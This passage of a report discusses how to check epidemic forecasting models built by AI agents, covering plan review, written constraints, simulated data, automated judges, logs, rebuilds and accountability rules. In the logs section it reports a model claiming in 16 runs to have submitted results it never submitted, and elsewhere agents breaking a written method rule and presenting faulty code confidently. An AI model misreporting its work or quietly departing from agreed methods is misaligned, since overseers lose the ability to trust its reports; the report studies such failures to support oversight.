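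Experts can also underestimate AI in advance. Before the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents solved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. The same group predicted the quality of the research much more accurately. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

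### Comparing AI with human error rates

An AI system's mistakes may look less alarming when compared with people's. In the earlier anecdote from Live Science, the client's own staff missed more cases than the AI system did. Scientists are fallible too. Mo cites a 2015 project that successfully replicated only 36% of psychology studies, and a survey of 1,500 scientists in which over 70% said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment.

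Expert reviewers are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. It would be unfair to require a generated model to satisfy every expert when a human-built model wouldn't either.

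It's therefore right to compare AI with real people rather than with a perfect expert, but error rates don't account for how many models each produces. If a modeller builds 20 models a year and 10% have a serious fault, colleagues have to find two bad models. If an agent builds 400 with half that error rate, they have to find 20, ten times as many. This doesn't matter if the office uses only one of the agent's models and checks it well, but it matters a lot if the office uses all 400.

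Models built by the same AI agent can also share errors. If ten health departments build their own models and one gets a recovery time wrong, the median of their forecasts will hardly change. If all ten use the same agent, they may all get the same wrong recovery time. The median forecast could then be worse, even if the agent makes fewer errors on average than the departments did.

Mo also points out that a colleague can explain why they chose a method, and has a reputation to lose if the explanation turns out to be false. An agent can give an explanation too, but it may not describe how the agent reached the result. This is a reason to keep better records of an agent's work, but not to prefer a less accurate model built by a person, particularly since people can't always explain their own choices.

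### Learning judgement without building models

Nguyen and Africa could judge the agents' papers partly because they had worked on the same problems. If agents do most of the modelling in future, fewer people will have that experience. Mo notes that a human researcher may spend weeks developing intuition about a problem before running any experiments, while an agent can produce hundreds of hypotheses in minutes and leave the person to decide which ones matter. The person then has to make the hardest judgement without first spending weeks thinking about the problem.

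The loss might be small for some tasks. In Petropoulos and colleagues' experiment, students chose models from charts about as well as practitioners did, so years of practice seem to add little to that skill. Forecasting experience didn't make the company planners good at adjusting forecasts either. They kept making small upward changes that did harm, perhaps because nobody regularly showed them the results. Building models by hand could be equally poor training if nobody checks the forecasts afterwards.

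Other evidence is more concerning. The more experienced flu teams tended to do better in the CDC's challenge. In doubting ERA's late-December results, Bracher and Funk drew on knowledge that people usually gain by working with hospital data as they arrive. Someone who receives a finished model and a good score may never see the first version of the December figures, and so may not gain that knowledge.

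Trainees could get some of this experience without writing all the code. They could record their own forecast each week before looking at the agent's, then compare both with the outcome and find out why they differed. They could also build a simple infection model by hand once, enter a wrong recovery rate and see how well calibration hides the error. This exercise might teach them more about checking parameters than repeatedly approving correct models. Managers would need to protect time for this training, because an agent will nearly always finish the week's forecast sooner than a trainee.

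To test whether this works, researchers could train one group of epidemiologists to build models by hand, a second to supervise agents from the start and a third to do both. After a year, all three groups would review the same generated models, some with planted errors. The group that only supervised agents might do just as well, since it would have seen many more models. If it missed errors that the other groups caught, health departments would have a reason to keep doing some modelling by hand, even when an agent's forecasts are better.

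## Procedures for checking generated models

Checks on a generated model can take anywhere from minutes to a whole winter. The table lists the checks for a weekly flu forecast, from the first plan to regular use, with rough estimates of the effort each one takes.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Who has to do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the plan | Wrong target, misread data, unfair test | Domain expert and forecasting expert | An hour or two each |
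| Written constraints | Shortcuts that somebody foresaw | Forecasting expert | Half a day, then reusable |
| Simulated data | Wrong equations or units | Modeller who didn't write the program | A day or two |
| Automated judge | Departures from a stated theory | Language model, then a domain expert | Cents per program, plus the expert's day |
| Test data and baseline | A winner that was only lucky | Forecasting expert | Minutes, but it uses up scarce data |
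| Plots of forecasts | Implausible curves, signs of leakage | Domain expert | Under an hour |
| Complete logs | Undisclosed changes to data or scores | Reviewer who can read code | Storage and about a day |
| Independent rebuild | Coding errors, undocumented choices | Second modeller or a different agent | Hours to days |
| Submission to a forecast hub | Leakage, failure in new conditions | Hub organisers and a weekly submitter | A season |

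### Reviewing the plan

An agent can write out its plan before it writes any code, so that a person can correct the plan first. Live Science describes a test of this, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in January 2026, on 293 coding tasks from 39 biomedical studies. Accuracy was below 40% when language models devised their own workflows, and 74% when a researcher reviewed their step-by-step plans before they wrote code.

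Other things changed besides human review, so this evidence for it is weaker than it looks. BioDSA's *DSWizard* describes the agent from the study, which explores the datasets, writes a plan and revises it until it is complete, turns the plan into Python, runs the code and repairs errors. The description includes no role for a human reviewer. The table shows how often four of the methods solved a task at the first attempt. The last column is the simple average of the other three.

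| Method | Easy (30 tasks) | Medium (38) | Hard (60) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSWizard | 90% | 76% | 55% | 74% |
| PlanPrompt | 63% | 58% | 48% | 56% |
| ManualPrompt | 63% | 37% | 13% | 38% |
| CoderAgent | 50% | 45% | 13% | 36% |

BioDSA gives DSWizard's score on hard tasks as 55% in one place and 48% in another. The 55% is probably right, because averaging it with the scores for the other difficulty levels gives the 74% that Live Science reports. That average gives the 30 easy tasks as much total weight as the 60 hard ones. Counting each of the 128 tasks equally, the success rate would be about 69%. The study had 128 tasks in Python and 165 in R, so the 74% probably covers only the Python tasks.

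An earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Clinical Research?*, helps to explain the middle rows. In it, Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024) tried giving the language model hints, such as common errors and the names of important columns (the ManualPrompt method). They also tried giving it step-by-step plans written by people. If PlanPrompt is this second method, the plan accounts for about half of the rise from 38% to 74%, and exploring the data, running the code and repairing it account for the rest. None of the four rows isolates what a person adds by reviewing an AI-written plan.

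The hand-written plans may also make the method look better than it is. The same team had written the reference solutions, so its plans could include correct choices that a reviewer of a new project would have to make unaided. In the earlier version, five rounds of self-correction raised the share of solved tasks by about 20 percentage points, but the language model was given the results of the test cases that decided whether its answer was correct. A new forecasting project has no such test cases unless an expert writes them.

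Work on drug discovery also suggests that the plan matters. Scale Labs found that agents could often solve tasks they had previously failed when given an expert's sequence of steps and choice of tools, but not the answer. However, finding an error in a plausible plan is a different task from writing a correct one. A direct test of expert review would compare the same agent's results with an unreviewed plan, a plan reviewed by an expert and a plan reviewed by a non-specialist, keeping everything else the same.

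Plan review is worth doing because it takes so little effort. Suppose an agent proposes to replace missing flu admissions with zeros and to test its candidates on the latest, corrected version of last winter's data. An epidemiologist would object to the zeros, and a forecasting expert would object to the corrected data. Each objection takes a sentence at this stage, but addressing it after a search of 2,000 programs would mean running the search again. A good programmer with neither kind of expertise might approve the plan, since an agent could carry it out as written.

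### Constraints on the agent

Nobody can approve every decision once the search starts, so people have to write down some of their objections in advance. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an agent to turn written forecasting guidance into a Python program. The agent gets six turns with its tools. It may fix errors but may not try to improve poor accuracy, and it must stop as soon as the scoring software reports no errors. It also may not write special rules or memorise constants for a named data series.

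In a flu model, the last rule would forbid a line that multiplies the forecast by 1.12 whenever the state is Texas. Such a line might improve the validation score only because Texas had an unusual winter. The ban on improving accuracy stops the agent from quietly replacing the agreed method with another, so whoever writes the guidance has to get the method right.

A generated program can break a written rule. One of ERA's programs used ComBat after the prompt had asked for LIGER. Software can enforce some rules. To check whether a program uses state names, a tester could replace them with random codes in every table and run the program again. If the forecasts change, the program is using the names. The test takes one extra run, but it would miss a program that identifies Texas by its population.

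*SL-BiLEM* (2026), an epidemic model that includes people's behaviour, restricts the language model more strictly. The language model only extracts policy events from documents, and a mechanistic model does the rest. An epidemiologist can therefore check a stored list of events, such as the date on which schools closed, before anyone simulates the effect of a policy. This design is sensible for advice on interventions, but it rules out inventing new models, and that freedom made ERA's search productive.

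### Simulated data with a known answer

Testers can also simulate an epidemic with known properties and check whether the program estimates them correctly. The flu program with the wrong recovery rate would fit the simulated admissions fairly well, but its estimates of recovery time and hospital share would be far from the values the testers had set. Testers could not find the error this directly with real admissions data because nobody knows the true values behind them.

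The simulation has to come from someone other than the agent that wrote the model. If the agent wrote both and mistakenly used a recovery rate of 5 in each, the two would agree and the check would miss the error. The statistical checks that Xu and colleagues tested had the same weakness and caught only 5% of errors when they used data simulated from the model itself.

The SL-BiLEM paper reports 27 experiments on synthetic data that tested whether the model could estimate the effect of an intervention. It reports a score of at least 0.85 on its own measure of accuracy, and uncertainty ranges that contained the true value every time. If these were 95% ranges and the experiments were independent, a perfectly calibrated model would achieve this about a quarter of the time, so the result is reassuring but doesn't measure calibration precisely. The experiments also provide little evidence about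 how the model handles effects missing from the simulated epidemics.

A test for generated models should itself be checked before use. Before running any AI agent on the heating task in SciResearch-Eval, Weston and colleagues compared the simulator with exact solutions and confirmed that it conserved energy. They then ran scripted strategies to see whether the scores ranked them correctly. One script had access to the true answer, another used a careful method, and others took obvious shortcuts. A flu forecasting team could check its own test by submitting one correct program and one with a planted error. If both pass, the test is too weak to be worth running on 2,000 candidates.

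### The automated judge

Martinson and colleagues added an automated judge to their search for flu, COVID-19 and RSV models to keep the programs consistent with epidemiological theory. Testing a program on simulated data can reveal wrong answers, and a judge that reads the code can identify the faulty structure that produced them. For instance, it could reject a program that is supposed to model fading immunity but never moves anyone back to the susceptible group.

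Judging every candidate program is affordable. Samaei and colleagues report that a complete EpidemIQs study, including a literature review, simulations and a written paper, cost about $1.57 in language-model time on average. Judging one program should cost a few cents, so judging all the programs in a search of 2,000 should cost tens of dollars.

The search can still concentrate the judge's mistakes at the top of the ranking. Suppose 200 of 2,000 programs ignore the theory, and the judge rejects 90% of these and approves all the others. Only 20 of the 1,820 approved programs, or about 1%, are unfaithful. But if ignoring the theory improves the score, the winner may well be one of the 20. An epidemiologist who read 50 approved programs at random would find an average of about 0.5 unfaithful ones, and would be much more likely to find them by reading the 50 with the best scores.

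### Test data, a baseline and plots

Repeated search against one set of held-out data can overfit, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also warns. Someone outside the search should therefore keep the final test data, score the chosen program once and record any later use. This leaves less data for the search. A team with four flu seasons that sets one aside has only three left for developing its model.

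The team should then compare the program with a simple baseline, such as the CDC's, separately for rising, peak and falling weeks. Anyone can run this comparison, but a forecasting expert should choose the baseline before seeing the results, because it's easy to pick a weak one after seeing them.

Plots can reveal problems that an average hides. Bracher and Funk found a clue to ERA's data leak in the ERA paper's supplementary plots. In Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the CDC ensemble's forecasts repeatedly did not line up with the admissions just before them. The plots showed corrected admissions, whereas the ensemble had started from the figures available at the time. A reader without experience of hospital data might have concluded that the ensemble was bad at forecasting.

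The CDC (2026) publishes a weekly document that is a good template for such plots. For each state, it shows reported admissions, the teams' forecasts, and the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of 52 places would finish in 26 minutes. The plots should include the weeks with the worst scores, because a developer choosing a few examples will tend to pick ones that look good.

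### Logs

A finished program doesn't show how many other programs the agent tried or whether it changed the data. Luo and colleagues found that an AI reviewer detected such problems far more often when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper. The log has to record what the software did, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In 33 of 198 runs of SciResearch-Eval at the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a limit on its input and never submitted an answer. In 16 of those runs, it said it had submitted its results or made a similar claim.

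Mo proposes that research tools automatically record prompts, outputs, times, settings and software versions. The record should also link each conclusion to its data, so that when the data change, the tool can flag everything that depends on them. If a state corrected its December admissions figures, for example, the team would immediately see which validation scores to recalculate.

A long search produces more material than anyone can read. Mo suggests automatic checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and a full review of high-stakes claims. Work would also stop at fixed points for a person to check it, such as the move from exploration to testing. For a flu model, the team can change its mind freely only until someone opens the test data.

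Mo acknowledges that detailed logs need storage and can expose sensitive data, which matters if the agent works with patient records. Researchers also have little incentive to submit such logs, since no major journal requires them. A health department can still make the logs a condition of buying or using a model.

### Rebuilding the model

In an independent rebuild, a second person or a different agent writes the program again from a written description, without seeing the original code. Both programs then forecast from the same data. If one forecasts 240 admissions and the other 310, either somebody made an error or the description left out a choice that matters. A rebuild would probably expose a recovery time entered as a daily rate, but it would not expose the tritium term missing from the TMAP8 model, because the term was also missing from the paper that the second program would follow.

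Rebuilding scientific software takes much less work with AI agents. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes how agents rewrote scientific programs after people had set the goals and the validation tests. One rewrite of a genetics tool, BamSurgeon, cut the processing time for a stretch of DNA from 1,610 seconds to 27 and also improved the accuracy measures. People could compare the new program with the old one. Across the projects, though, the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they often presented faulty code with full confidence. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to investigate any differences between the two versions, which may take longer than the rebuild.

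Outsiders can also reanalyse the forecasts without rebuilding anything. Bracher and Funk traced ERA's leak this way and didn't need its search code. So publishing every forecast with its date is an easy way to let other people find a problem.

### Submitting forecasts before the outcome

Submitting forecasts to a hub exposes leaks that nobody thought to look for, and people outside the team keep the record. Weekly submission is easy to automate once the model works. The main drawback is the delay, since a team that finishes a flu model in March has to wait until the next winter for a serious test.

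In the meantime, a team can run a retrospective test on stored copies of the data as it stood on each forecast date. Bracher and Funk point to EpiBenchmark, new software that fetches and freezes such copies so that others can reproduce the scores. But the software can't remove what a language model already learned about past winters.

A record of prospective forecasts is evidence about whatever stayed the same while the team collected it. If one program made all the forecasts, the record is evidence about that program. If a search wrote a new program every week, the record is evidence about the whole procedure, including the people who intervened, but not about the newest program, which has not yet forecast anything. A department using such a system should keep the previous program ready and compare its forecast with the new program's before publishing either.

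### AI reviewers

A reviewer needs to notice when a model fits well but is wrong. SciResearch-Eval measured this ability in agents that did the work themselves, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well they would review someone else's model. In runs at default settings where the supplied simulator lacked part of the real physics, Claude Fable 5.2 named the missing effect 89% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 66% and Claude Opus 5.5 35%.

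More reasoning helped Opus a great deal. It named the effect in 65% of runs at the next setting up and in 92% at the one above that, while the cost of a run rose from $0.14 to $0.28 and then $1.54. Even $1.54 is trivial compared with the cost of an expert's hour, so the slower setting is generally worth paying for when a team uses an AI reviewer. But the accuracy scores of older and open-weight language models did not measurably improve when Weston and colleagues raised the setting.

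Telling the three Claude 5.5 models that their ranges were probably too narrow did not change their results. Advice on good scientific practice helped only Opus, and only slightly. Advice to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate made the interval scores 1.6 to 2.5 times better, but the ranges still missed the truth almost as often. A general prompt such as "Check this flu model carefully" is therefore unlikely to be useful. A prompt such as "Compare the fitted duration of infection with published estimates" gives the reviewer a specific task, but a domain expert has to know that the duration matters.

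Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches effects the first one misses. At the rates above, Astra and Opus would both miss an effect in 22% of cases if their misses were independent (0.34 × 0.65). But when the missing effect was heat escaping through the sides of the sample, Astra named it in one of 33 runs and Opus in none, even though different companies built them. Fable did better on these samples, with ranges that contained the true values 97% of the time, compared with 85% for Astra.

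A review can be much less effective when the reviewer shares the agent's misconceptions. Suppose 10% of an agent's models contain a serious error and the reviewer misses 20% of errors. If it is equally likely to miss every kind of error, 2% of the models still contain one after the review. If instead half of the errors come from a misconception the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those and 20% of the rest, 6% of the models still contain one. A team that measured its reviewer on randomly planted errors could easily expect 2% and get 6%, so it should also test the reviewer on errors the agent has made. The test should include sound models too, because a reviewer that objects to everything would otherwise score well.

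A language model can usefully check its own work if the check brings in evidence. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to discover hidden scientific laws by running experiments. In about a quarter of the failures they categorised, the agent recognised evidence against its belief but kept the belief. Their system, EpiCompass, tests each hypothesis against all the experiments so far and records which results conflict with it. When the agent first tries to submit an answer, it has to review the whole record and then revise the answer, confirm it or run more experiments.

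EpiCompass beat the other methods on three benchmarks, with relative gains in accuracy of up to 21% on one of them. The final check was only one of several changes, though it appeared to contribute in ablation tests. The check works by giving the language model outside results, so it can't help with problems on which no experiments have been done.

AI judges are more dependable on narrow questions. Weston and colleagues used two language models to decide whether each of 1,684 written conclusions named the hidden effect, and the two agreed on 98% of them. The effect was already known, so the judges only had to recognise it in the text, whereas a reviewer of a new flu model has to find it. For now, AI reviewers look most useful for answering long lists of specific questions and passing the doubtful answers to an expert. The expert also needs time to read some of the models that passed, because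 automation bias will otherwise lead them to accept the AI's approval as final.

### Who answers for the model

Mo argues that a named person should be responsible for verifying each contribution an AI system makes to a study. Banks, governments and regulators have had to settle similar questions for ordinary models, and three of their documents are useful precedents. An organisation should check for later editions before relying on the details.

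US bank regulators issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, in 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which informed people who didn't build a model examine its assumptions and limits and can get it changed. They need the technical skill to find faults, an incentive to look for them and enough standing that others act on what they find. A junior analyst who spots a wrong recovery rate but can't delay the forecast would have the skill but lack the standing. Under the guidance, banks should also compare model results with actual outcomes, review each model at least once a year and validate significant changes.

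The UK government published the Aqua Book in 2015, after analytical errors had forced it to cancel a rail franchise competition. The Aqua Book separates the roles of commissioning an analysis, carrying it out and assuring its quality, and calls for checking in proportion to the risk. For models that are critical to a department's work, a senior responsible owner is accountable for the model and its use. The owner need not be able to read the code but has to make sure that someone competent has checked it.

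The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models that support decisions about drugs. Under the draft, a company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then judges the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence. The draft focuses more on this evidence than on the qualifications of an individual reviewer, and it places the responsibility on the company. It doesn't cover hospital forecasts, but its method would be easy to apply to them. A flu model that is one of 37 in an ensemble would need less checking than the same model would if a hospital used it alone to decide whether to cancel operations.

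All three approaches suit a model that changes a few times a year better than one that a search rewrites every week. If a full validation takes five working days, validating a year's 52 programs takes 260 working days, about a year's work for one person. Skipping validation because the changes are routine would be worse, since each new program could contain a new error.

A more practical arrangement is to validate the procedure and limit what can change without another review. The approved procedure would fix the target, the data sources, the scoring rule, the constraints on the agent and the automatic tests. Each week, the responsible person would see the new program's forecasts next to those of the old program and the baseline, with a list of any failed tests. A full review would be required for any new data source or scoring rule, or for any fitted quantity outside its agreed range, such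 as a flu infection lasting less than two days. The FDA already accepts a version of this for medical devices that use AI, by letting manufacturers describe future changes and the tests for them in advance.

The responsible person also needs a fallback. If the only choice on Wednesday afternoon is between publishing a doubtful forecast and publishing none, there will be strong pressure to approve the doubtful one. Keeping last week's program and a simple baseline ready takes almost no effort, and it lets the reviewer reject the new program and still give hospitals a forecast.
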